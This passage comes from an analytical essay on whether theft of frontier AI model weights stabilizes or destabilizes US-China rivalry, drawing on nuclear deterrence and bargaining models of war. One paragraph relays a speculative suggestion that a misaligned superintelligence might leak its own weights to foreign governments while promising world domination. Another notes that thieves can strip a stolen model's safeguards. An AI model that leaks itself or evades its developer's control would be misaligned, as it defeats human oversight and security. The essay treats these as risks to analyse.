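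These effects can occur without a theft. People are already calling for a national project, though no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Perfect security would not help either, because it would prevent all theft and leave the lagging state without a copy of the leader's model to reassure it.

It is hard to know how Beijing would interpret such a project. The Chinese writing on AI risk that jacquesthibs (2026) surveys in *Trump on superintelligence* focuses more on the technology itself. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that has goals in conflict with people's and threatens human survival. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A government with that fear might find a secret American project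 alarming both because it could succeed and because it could fail to control its AI.

There is also some evidence that diplomacy can continue despite fear of theft. Two months after the agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so the agreement may not amount to much, but the accusations did not prevent the talks.

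Those who think leakage stabilizes can reply that the security services are moving into AI anyway. The NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, and *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports how broad its ambitions are. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an effort by the agency that resembles a secret regulatory regime and was prompted by alarm about encryption rather than theft. If the agency would be involved in any case, theft deserves less of the blame for its involvement. VandeHei's account also complicates the assumption that security agencies always speed AI up, because here the agency was trying to slow it down. But testing and regulating models are different from moving laboratories behind military fences, and fear of theft is a much more direct reason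 for that move.

The leader can also try to show its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* covers several ways, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, and setting rules for how a government project may use its AI internally. But a rival has to be able to check such promises, and the secrecy that guards against theft makes checking harder.

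### Copies without safeguards

A thief escapes the company's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. If the stolen model is unreleased, the thief may not need to, because the developer may not have added safeguards yet. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the theft happens while the company is still working on its safeguards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to open-weight models, but says stolen weights may come without any of the mitigations. It also says that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons companies have to release models carefully. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

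This could disturb relations between great powers in two ways. The thief might lose control of a model that it did not build and does not fully understand, and the resulting accident could spread beyond the thief's borders. Or a third party might get hold of the copy and cause a crisis between the two powers. For example, a criminal group might use a stolen American model to attack a Chinese power grid. Investigators in Beijing who found traces of the model could then conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that Washington was responsible. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that third parties could use AI for deception, making miscalculation in a crisis more likely.

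Leakage may not require a human thief. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that a misaligned superintelligence might send copies of its own code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with engineering instructions and a promise of world domination. This is much more speculative than espionage, but it would defeat any security plan that didn't account for the model helping to leak itself.

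But a superpower that has stolen a valuable model has good reasons not to share it, because doing so would give away its own advantage and arm groups that might attack it. Chinese companies already worry about theft. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites a 2021 report by several Chinese AI laboratories that noted that models could be stolen, and a later Tencent report on measures to protect weights. The paper identifies preventing such theft as common ground between the two countries. This interest in secrecy makes deliberate sharing less likely, but it does less to prevent a second theft, since the leader also wanted to keep its weights secret and failed.

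### How the mechanisms come apart

The table sets out what each mechanism needs and what would stop it.

| Mechanism | Needs a leader that values its lead? | Needs an actual theft? | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time for safety | Yes | No, though a theft makes it worse | Safety work takes little time |
| Early use or attack | Yes | Only for an attack on the thief | Acting costs more than losing the lead |
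| Militarization and secrecy | No | No | The rival can verify that the purpose is defensive |
| Copies without safeguards | No | Yes | The thief controls and guards its copy |

A leading power that would be content with parity has no reason to cut short its safety work when a rival catches up, and nothing to gain by striking first. But it might still put its laboratories under military guard to keep weights away from terrorists, and its rival might misread the purpose of the guards. If a thief got past the guards, the stolen copy would be as dangerous as any other.

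Better security also affects these mechanisms differently. It preserves the leader's time for safety work, reduces the temptation to act early and prevents unsafe copies from spreading. But it can also make militarization worse, especially if it relies on soldiers and secrecy. Someone who fears rushed safety work or uncontrolled copies should therefore want much stronger security. For someone who mainly fears a security dilemma, who provides the security and how much of it the rival can see should matter at least as much as how strong it is.

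## The case that theft changes little

Some analysts doubt that it matters much which state holds the best model, as both the stabilizing and destabilizing cases assume. One reason is that nuclear weapons limit what any AI lead can do. Another is that weights are of little use without chips, skilled people and organizations able to use them. China may also already be so close behind that it has little left to steal. Few of these analysts write about theft directly, but if a lead matters little, losing it to theft also matters little.

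### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current models to superintelligence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

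If we assume that an AI can do whatever physics permits, we can imagine threats that no policy could meet. Fearon therefore asks what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It could not predict which attack route a general will pick by tossing a coin in private. It also could not forecast the outcome of a process that depends on countless interactions it has no data about, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year.

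Following Thomas Schelling, Fearon holds that nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To reverse this, AI would have to give its owner either a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can launch them, or a nearly perfect defence against whatever the rival does launch.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. The defender can add decoys, or hide weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's country.

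Some arithmetic shows why the lack of testing matters so much. Suppose a state has 200 hidden or mobile weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others (again, invented figures). The chance of destroying all 200 is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. If the chance per weapon were 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be 82%. An attacker deciding whether to strike would need to know which of the two figures was right, and without a full rehearsal it would be guessing. Even 82% leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one weapon survives.

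Fearon argues that a cyberattack on the rival's command networks would not solve the problem because its effects would be temporary. The attacker would still have to bomb the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the networks recovered. The rival can also isolate its nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously than it does now.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. A state facing a much better missile shield could build hypersonic missiles or partly orbital weapons, whose paths can change unpredictably, and launch them among decoys. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and sees no reason why small nuclear devices should be different. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently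 in part because it worries about American defences.

He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He offers no remedy for that case, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a small nuclear arsenal gives. The country has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to coerce the Kim regime into giving up its weapons programme.

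Nuclear weapons do not rule out major war, but Fearon says they change intense conflicts from wrestling matches into auctions. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if the other cares more about the prize. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The result of a war over Taiwan, for example, would depend at least as much on how strongly Washington and Beijing cared about the island as on whose forces were better. A stolen model might improve China's forces, but it would not make China care more about Taiwan. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly say in an interview with 80,000 Hours that states have found it difficult to impose their political preferences fully on nuclear-armed rivals.

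If Fearon is right, expected theft does little to make the competition either more or less stable. The laggard in the earlier inequality compared the harm from the leader's dominance, *D*, with the harm from war, *W*. Nuclear weapons that protect the laggard from conquest make *D* smaller. If *D* falls from 100 to 40 while *W* stays at 80, the laggard has no reason to attack even if it expects to steal nothing. The leader also has less reason to attack, because the lead it would be protecting is worth less.

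Under Fearon's argument, AI could still matter in smaller conflicts. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A stolen model that improved China's targeting could therefore affect a regional war without threatening the survival of the United States.

The most serious objection to his argument is that AI might advance weapons too quickly for rivals to protect their nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that technology has so far advanced slowly enough for them to do so. It imagines the United States acquiring a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Each side would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify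 their forces. AI that automated weapons research might create a similar gap. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, so the leader could build it quickly and in large numbers.

Many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys and better isolated networks, don't require advanced AI, but they take time to put in place. He concedes that speed could matter and that the measures states take to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous. If the leader's weapons research became very fast, theft might matter because a stolen copy of the model could help the laggard design its countermeasures sooner, though the laggard would still have to build them in its own factories.

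### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, political leaders may not agree with him. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that the actual pace and consequences of AI progress matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about them. The collection's editors apply this to Fearon's argument, writing that a disarming strike made possible by AGI may be a technical fantasy, but a state that feared its rival would soon be capable of one might attack anyway.

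This reply is strong because expected theft affects behaviour only through beliefs. A president who thinks AGI will decide the century's balance of power will treat the loss of its weights as a catastrophe, even if political scientists disagree with that prediction.

But leaders also know roughly what nuclear retaliation would do to their cities, while they can only guess at the advantage they would gain or protect by attacking an AI project. Mueller himself writes that even a small chance of catastrophic loss tends to make leaders take a nuclear threat seriously. A government that exaggerates the power of AI may therefore still hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

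A government has less reason to hesitate over smaller attacks than over open war. Mueller is certain that some limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation, though nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies. Mistaken beliefs about AI are therefore more likely to lead to sabotage, threats and crash programmes than to open war. Expected theft could still do considerable harm in these ways. Anyone who thinks theft changes little has to persuade governments of it or reassure them, and Mueller also suggests methods of reassurance.

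### Chips, know-how and adoption

Theft can give the laggard AI as good as the leader's without letting it run as many copies. If one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, it writes 4.32 million a day. At the upper limit of RAND's 2024 estimate, half a cent per thousand tokens, running that copy costs about $22 a day. Running a million copies would cost about $8 billion a year, and the thief would need enough chips to run them all at once.

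If the leader has enough chips to run a million copies of a model and the laggard has enough for 100,000, stealing the weights gives the laggard copies of the same quality but only a tenth as many. How much this matters depends on the task. A research programme that tests thousands of ideas in parallel needs many copies, but a search for one exploitable flaw in a rival's power grid may need only a few, in which case 100,000 copies would do nearly as well as a million.

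Know-how is a second limit, and the best evidence about it comes from weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, ask why the United States has kept its lead in advanced weapons despite extensive Chinese cyber espionage. They argue that copying is faster and cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can easily acquire the industry it needs to use foreign designs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily.

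Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. By 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany also quickly matched the Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete.

Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new component can interfere with others. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together is now *tacit*, meaning people acquire it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also spread across large teams, so a spy can't get it by stealing a blueprint or recruiting one engineer. Gilli and Gilli's modern case is China, which in their view has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite having access to foreign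 technology.

In an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions that only the original team understands. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers did not know why. China may have made progress since 2019, but the decades of work would still support his point that access to designs does not replace experience. Likewise, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after its spies obtained American bomb designs.

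Most of this argument does not apply to stolen AI weights. They are already the finished product, whereas someone who steals a fighter's design still has to build the aircraft. The thief can also run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. Training a model takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, but running one takes much less. It requires suitable chips and people who can operate a large model, and China has both. Gilli and Gilli's two conditions therefore largely hold for running stolen weights.

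A thief who has the weights would still find it hard to turn them into better weapons. If the model designs a better engine, the thief still has to cast the turbine blades and assemble them to tolerances of a tenth of a millimetre. Putting the model inside a weapon is also hard, because software engineering causes most of the delays and problems in advanced weapon systems, Gilli and Gilli report, and one small error among millions of lines of code can ground an aircraft. Training a successor to the stolen model also takes know-how that does not come with the weights. Theft should therefore help quickly with work that a model can do on a computer, such as hacking or analysing intelligence, and slowly with weapons.

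A very capable model might weaken even this limit by supplying some of the missing know-how. For example, it could analyze test data and suggest why an engine keeps exploding. The laggard would still have to make new parts and test them, but it might need fewer attempts.

*Adoption*, the work of fitting a technology into an army or an economy, also takes time. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for drone swarms becomes a military capability only after factories produce the drones and armies learn to use them, which takes thousands of small decisions that people disagree about. He thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, which probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI. Mueller expects that major economies and armed forces will take more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Over such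 a period, neither a six-month lead in models nor the theft of that lead would matter much.

But slow adoption makes theft unimportant only if the country behind in AI is also slow to adopt it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. Such a "fast follower" would find attacks on American AI counterproductive, but it would presumably make espionage a priority. A country that already had the factories, the engineers and the will to reorganize its army might lack only the model, which theft would supply.

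### How much is left to steal

Gilli and Gilli explain why a lagging country might fail to catch up even with stolen designs. If published models are representative, China has nearly caught up in AI anyway.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

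The exact figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day each day. But other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months using METR's data on task length, which implies that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. In July, *Kimi K3*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, judged that the gap had shrunk from the six to nine months that people had been debating to perhaps three to five.

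The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for this work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (also Chinese), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

By these figures, a Chinese laboratory that stole the best public American model on its release day would gain roughly three months in general ability and six or seven in hacking. Three months is probably too little to change the balance between nuclear powers, but a few months in hacking can matter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted users, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 showed similarly strong abilities about five months later. An early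 theft of Mythos would have deprived defenders of much of that head start.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a spy would aim for the best model inside the company. If that model were, hypothetically, five months ahead of anything public, stealing it would gain the laggard about eight months instead of three. Chinese companies may be holding back better models too, which would reduce the gain. Published scores can't show how large either effect is.

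Leakage may itself be one reason the gap is small. In September, American agencies accused companies including Moonshot and Z.ai, the makers of Kimi and GLM-5.3, of distillation. If distillation saved these companies months of work, the three-month gap would be evidence that leakage matters, and a leader that stopped distillation would make its weights more worth stealing. The companies also have their own talent, and *Kimi K3* attributes Moonshot's success to good work on data, algorithms and other known ways of improving models. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how far behind these companies would be without distillation.

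### Preparing for a rival with comparable AI

A government that expects its lead to be short, or to matter less than people fear, can put more effort into withstanding a rival's AI and less into staying ahead. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this approach for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think it would be dangerous for the United States to race all-out because it believes that whoever first reaches AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

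Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. Its first priority would be to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology took. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The closest parallel is the secure second strike, which made it less important to know exactly what the other side was building.

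Others have proposed similar ideas. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) calls for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience" as an alternative to MAIM's threats of attack.

Preparing for a rival with comparable AI would also limit the damage from theft, since it would matter less whether the rival had built its model or stolen it. But the preparation is expensive. In his earlier chapter, Mueller warned that a country pays for most defences before it knows whether it needs them, and that an attacker can look for whatever the defender left unprotected. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. And if the United States spread its models over more data centres so that no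 single attack could stop its work, thieves would have more places to steal them from, a risk that is reasonable only if theft changes little.

That assumption could prove wrong. The nuclear argument would fail if AI let a state reliably track missile submarines and its rivals could not adapt in time. One early sign would be nuclear powers hurrying to relocate their weapons. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could retreat to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if they could no longer hide in the oceans.

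A laggard would provide evidence against the argument about chips and know-how if it stole a model and then improved its own models much faster than its chips and staff could explain, because the stolen copy was doing the research. Outsiders might not recognize this for months, since they could mistake it for ordinary progress. They would have evidence against the claim that little is left to steal as soon as the leader released or described a private model a year or more ahead of China's best.

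The assumption that theft changes little could also prove wrong because of how governments act. If Washington threatened to use force over a stolen model, or Beijing attacked a data centre because it could no longer steal from it, theft would have greatly changed relations between two nuclear powers, even if the weights saved only three months of development time.

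## Whether an even balance of power prevents war

Theft can stabilize the competition by making rivals more equal only if equal rivals are less likely to fight than unequal ones. Scholars of international relations have disagreed about this for decades, mostly with armies, industry and population in mind.

### Balance of power and power transition

*Balance-of-power theory* holds that an even balance of power prevents war. No world government protects states from each other, so only the strength of other states restrains each one. A state far stronger than its neighbours can keep raising its demands until a neighbour would rather fight than give in. Two states of about equal strength each expect a war to bring heavy losses and an uncertain result, so each demands less. Some versions of the theory depend on several states combining against any one that grows too strong. Others, such as those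 of Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer, also apply to two rivals alone, which is closer to the situation between the United States and China.

A. F. K. Organski developed *power transition theory*, which holds that parity makes war more likely. He and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, a dominant state sets the rules of international politics to suit itself. While it is much stronger than every other state, peace lasts because it gets what it wants without fighting and no weaker state would be foolish enough to attack. War is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules becomes about as strong as the dominant state, because both sides can then believe they have a good chance of winning.

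If a stolen American model brought China's armed forces level with those of the United States, a balance-of-power theorist would expect Washington to become more careful about what it demanded. A power transition theorist would worry that Beijing now had a fair chance of overturning rules it had always disliked.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that each school had focused on one half of the same process. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more likely to give in to any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. It is hard to work out in words which effect is larger, so Powell built a mathematical model.

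### Power and benefits

In the model, two states bargain over something both want, such as territory. The laggard now holds a share *q* of it and has a chance *p* of winning a war for all of it. War would harm both sides, and neither knows exactly how much it would harm the other. The states take turns proposing a new division, and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer or attack.

Powell calls a state dissatisfied if fighting would leave it better off than keeping what it has, even after the damage of war. Two states can't both be dissatisfied, because war adds nothing to what they are dividing and harms both. If the laggard is dissatisfied and the leader knows how much war would hurt the laggard, the leader offers just enough that the laggard has nothing to gain by fighting, and there is no war. If the leader doesn't know, a larger offer makes war less likely but gives more away,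 so the leader often offers less than it would take to be sure of peace.

Powell works out the risk for states that simply maximize their expected gains and whose costs of war are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and the full value of the prize. The probability of war is then

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as the gap between *p* and *q* is no more than one half. For larger gaps it stays at one quarter.

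For example, a laggard might hold 30% of the prize but have a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war. If the leader concedes nothing, the laggard attacks whenever its losses from fighting would be worth less than 20% of the prize, which has a 20% chance of being true. A leader whose own losses from fighting would be worth less than 60% of the prize does best to concede nothing and run this risk. A leader that would lose more from fighting concedes something and runs an average risk of 10%. The overall probability of war is therefore 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%, which matches the formula's 0.2 − 0.04.

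Power is exactly even in this example, and the risk is still 16%. It would be zero if the laggard held half the prize. It would also be zero between very unequal states if a laggard with a 10% chance of winning held 10% of the prize. The risk depends on how well the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power, so neither parity nor preponderance is safe in itself.

That central result depends less on the model's assumptions than the percentages do. Powell shows that the risk of war is lowest when power and benefits match, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, provided neither state is risk-seeking. The 16% depends on the assumption that war might cost almost nothing. If even the least costly war would cost each side more than the gap between *p* and *q*, the model gives no risk of war. Nuclear weapons raise that minimum cost, which supports Fearon's view that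 they make an AI lead matter less. The mismatch between power and benefits should matter more for sabotage, blockades and other limited attacks, whose costs a government might think it could bear.

The result also depends on how states bargain. In an earlier model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, one state takes something and the other either accepts the loss or fights, and the distribution of power does not affect the risk of war. A sudden Chinese landing on a disputed island would fit that model better than Powell's, in which any use of force means war.

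### Parity in the data on past wars

Powell thought his result might explain why statistical studies disagreed. Siverson and Tennefoss found parity safer in conflicts between 1815 and 1965. Kim found preponderance safer in great-power wars from 1648 to 1815, and Moul found the same in disputes among Europe's great powers from 1815 to 1939. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found parity safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Few of these studies accounted for what each state held before the fighting, so the effects they attributed to the balance of power could have come from a mismatch between power and possessions. Powell had no ready remedy, because it is hard to measure how much a state values what it already has.

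Later studies of pairs of states at first tended to find parity dangerous. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found war more likely between those of roughly equal power. But when Bremer analyzed several conditions together, a shared border ranked first among the six that characterized a war-prone pair, and the lack of an overwhelming power advantage ranked only fifth.

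Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, argue that parity gives a challenger the opportunity to fight but not a motive. They treated extraordinary military buildups as a sign of motive, and expected war to become much more likely when a challenger had reached parity with the dominant state and was building up its military faster. Such a challenger is similar to Powell's dissatisfied state, with arms spending used as a proxy for dissatisfaction, which nobody can observe.

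Two later studies cast doubt on the evidence about parity. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that most studies neglect the size of the countries involved. Large, powerful countries have more means and more reasons to fight, whoever their opponent is. Once he accounted for this, unequal pairs still looked more peaceful than equal ones, but a gain in power by one country raised the risk of conflict. By Hegre's results, a laggard that gains power through theft makes conflict more likely in two ways, because it makes the pair more equal and adds to its own power. The leader's own progress also raises the risk, because its added power increases the risk more than the wider gap reduces it.

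Gibler (2017) goes further in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, arguing that the link between parity and conflict is a by-product of geography. New states tend to appear in clusters, as they did when Spain's American empire broke up. Neighbours in a cluster develop under similar conditions, so they end up similarly strong, and they may also dispute their borders. When Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states entered the international system, the link between parity and militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between parity and the wars of that period, most of which involved unequal states or coalitions.

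The findings also depend on how a researcher arranges the data. Williams, in *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, analysed militarized confrontations between 1816 and 2014. When he asked which state in a pair started a confrontation, the stronger one was more likely to, as balance-of-power theory implies. When he ignored who started it, lopsided pairs were less likely to have a confrontation, as power transition theory implies. Williams says he doesn't really know why the results differ. They may not conflict, since the stronger state could start most of the confrontations in lopsided pairs even if such pairs seldom have them.

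The effects were small in any case, so how evenly two states were matched revealed very little about whether they would fight. By Williams's estimates, a state ten times as powerful as its counterpart had only about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than an equally powerful one, while being neighbours multiplied the odds by about 23.

All this is weak evidence about stolen AI. The usual measure of power in this research, which Williams also uses, combines a country's share of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. None of these would change right away if China copied the best American model. Gibler also finds that the relative strength of states has hardly changed over time, so past data contain few sudden jumps to learn from. Most of the pairs also had no nuclear weapons, so studies of nuclear pairs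 are a closer comparison.

### What theft does to the mismatch

Powell's model is more useful than the statistics because it shows which facts determine whether an even balance prevents war. Suppose the leader's AI has cut the laggard's chance of winning a war to 30%, and stealing the model weights would raise it to 50%. The table applies Powell's formula to three possible divisions of the benefits.

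| Laggard's share of the benefits | Risk of war without theft | Risk of war after theft | Dissatisfied state without theft | Dissatisfied state after theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 16% | Neither | Laggard |
| 40% | 9% | 9% | Leader | Laggard |
| 50% | 16% | 0% | Leader | Neither |

In every row, the same theft leads to parity. If the laggard holds 30%, the existing settlement suited the old balance of power and the theft upsets it, which is the danger that power transition theorists describe. If the laggard holds half, AI has made the leader more powerful than the settlement reflects, giving it a reason to revise the settlement by force, and the theft removes that reason. If the laggard holds 40%, the theft leaves the risk unchanged, but the state that wants a new settlement is now the laggard rather than the leader.

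More generally, if theft raises the laggard's chance of winning from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and neither gap exceeds one half, it lowers the risk of war when

*q* > (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / 2.

Theft helps stability if the laggard already holds more than the average of what its power would justify without the theft and what its power would justify after it.

Estimating *q* for China would require valuing the status of Taiwan, American alliances in Asia, trade rules and controls on chip exports, then comparing Beijing's share with its power. Washington and Beijing would probably give different answers. Lemke and Werner's measure offers a rough substitute, since China would seem to want more than it had if it were arming faster than the United States. But a state that catches up by stealing model weights needs no military buildup, so its rival would lose one of the few visible signs of its intentions.

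Theft could shift the odds of winning quickly, because a thief can copy a model in far less time than the decades that territory and alliances can take to change. But a stolen model would help hackers long before it improved ships or missiles. Diplomats might therefore have time to adjust the terms before the balance in conventional war had moved far. They would have little time to do so in cyber conflict, so a gap between power and benefits is more likely to open there. Cyberattacks are also among the attacks whose consequences a government is most likely to think it can bear.

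The effect of theft also depends on how far ahead the leader would have got without it. The best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public American one by about three months. If the gap between unreleased models is similar, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are close together and theft hardly affects the risk either way. But if the leader is on the verge of fully automating AI research, its chance of winning a war might rise much faster than any treaty could be revised, and a theft could then prevent a larger mismatch than it caused.

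In Powell's model, giving the dissatisfied state more corrects a mismatch because the concession doesn't change either side's chance of winning a war. Concessions involving AI would often shift those chances. If Washington relaxed its controls on advanced chips, Beijing would have less to complain about but could also run many more copies of a stolen model, so its power would rise along with its share. Fearon analyzed this kind of problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), using the example of territory that strengthens whoever gains it. Concessions over fishing rights or tariffs would probably add less to Beijing's military power than chips would, though they might also satisfy it less.

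Powell's model also assumes that the balance of power is fixed and that both sides know what it is. After a secret theft, the victim no longer knows the balance. And if both sides expect the balance to shift, one of them may be tempted to attack before it does.

Expecting a theft gives governments time to negotiate, but the theft may never happen. Suppose the laggard holds 30% of the benefits, and the leader raises the laggard's share to 50% because it expects its weights to be stolen. If the theft succeeds, power and benefits match. If it fails, the laggard holds half the benefits with a 30% chance of winning a war, and the risk of war is again 16%, this time because the leader wants its concession back. Raising the laggard's share to 40% instead leaves a risk of 9% whether or not the theft succeeds. If the chance of theft is one half, that is slightly worse than conceding nothing, which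 carries an average risk of 8%.

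## Preventive attack by the leader or by the laggard

Even if a settlement suits today's balance of power, a state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight while its chances are good. Expected theft can give the leader, rather than the laggard, this reason to attack.

### The commitment problem

Both sides lose something by fighting, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives two broad reasons why states fail to agree on one. They may not know each other's strength or resolve, as in his earlier model. Or they may have full information and still fight, because one of them will later have reason to break the bargain and nobody can stop it from doing so.

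*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) used the second reason to explain preventive war. Suppose the leader and the laggard agree about who would win a war today, who would win next year and how much damage a war would do. To avoid a war, the leader would gladly promise not to raise its demands once AI has made it stronger. But a stronger leader will be able to get more, and no court can hold it to the promise. The laggard therefore compares fighting now with the worse peace it will have to accept later.

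On this account, the declining state may attack because it fears being forced into concessions later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to press Washington for concessions. Similarly, Beijing could fear that an American lead in AI would let Washington dictate terms over Taiwan or trade, even if it didn't expect an American invasion.

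Fearon also discusses 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push for more there. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war.

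*Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could make such a promise about AI believable. Governments usually make a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt them, for instance by promising in public and so putting their reputation at risk. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need a good reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The officials who made the promise may also have left office or changed their minds by the time it matters.

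According to the paper, reassurance is more likely to work when the laggard doubts that AI will bring such an advantage or expects the advantage to be temporary. Reassurance then has to last only until the laggard catches up. Expected theft should shorten that wait, which would make a modest promise more useful.

Fearon also mentions that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make compensating territorial gains. Theft compensates the laggard in a similar way, but the leader has not agreed to it and may now be the state in decline.

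### When a state attacks

The argument can be turned into a condition for attack. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A state that expects to decline has a chance *p* of winning today. It values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is less than 1, so owning the prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). War costs it *c*. Fighting now is therefore worth

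*p*/(1 − δ) − *c*.

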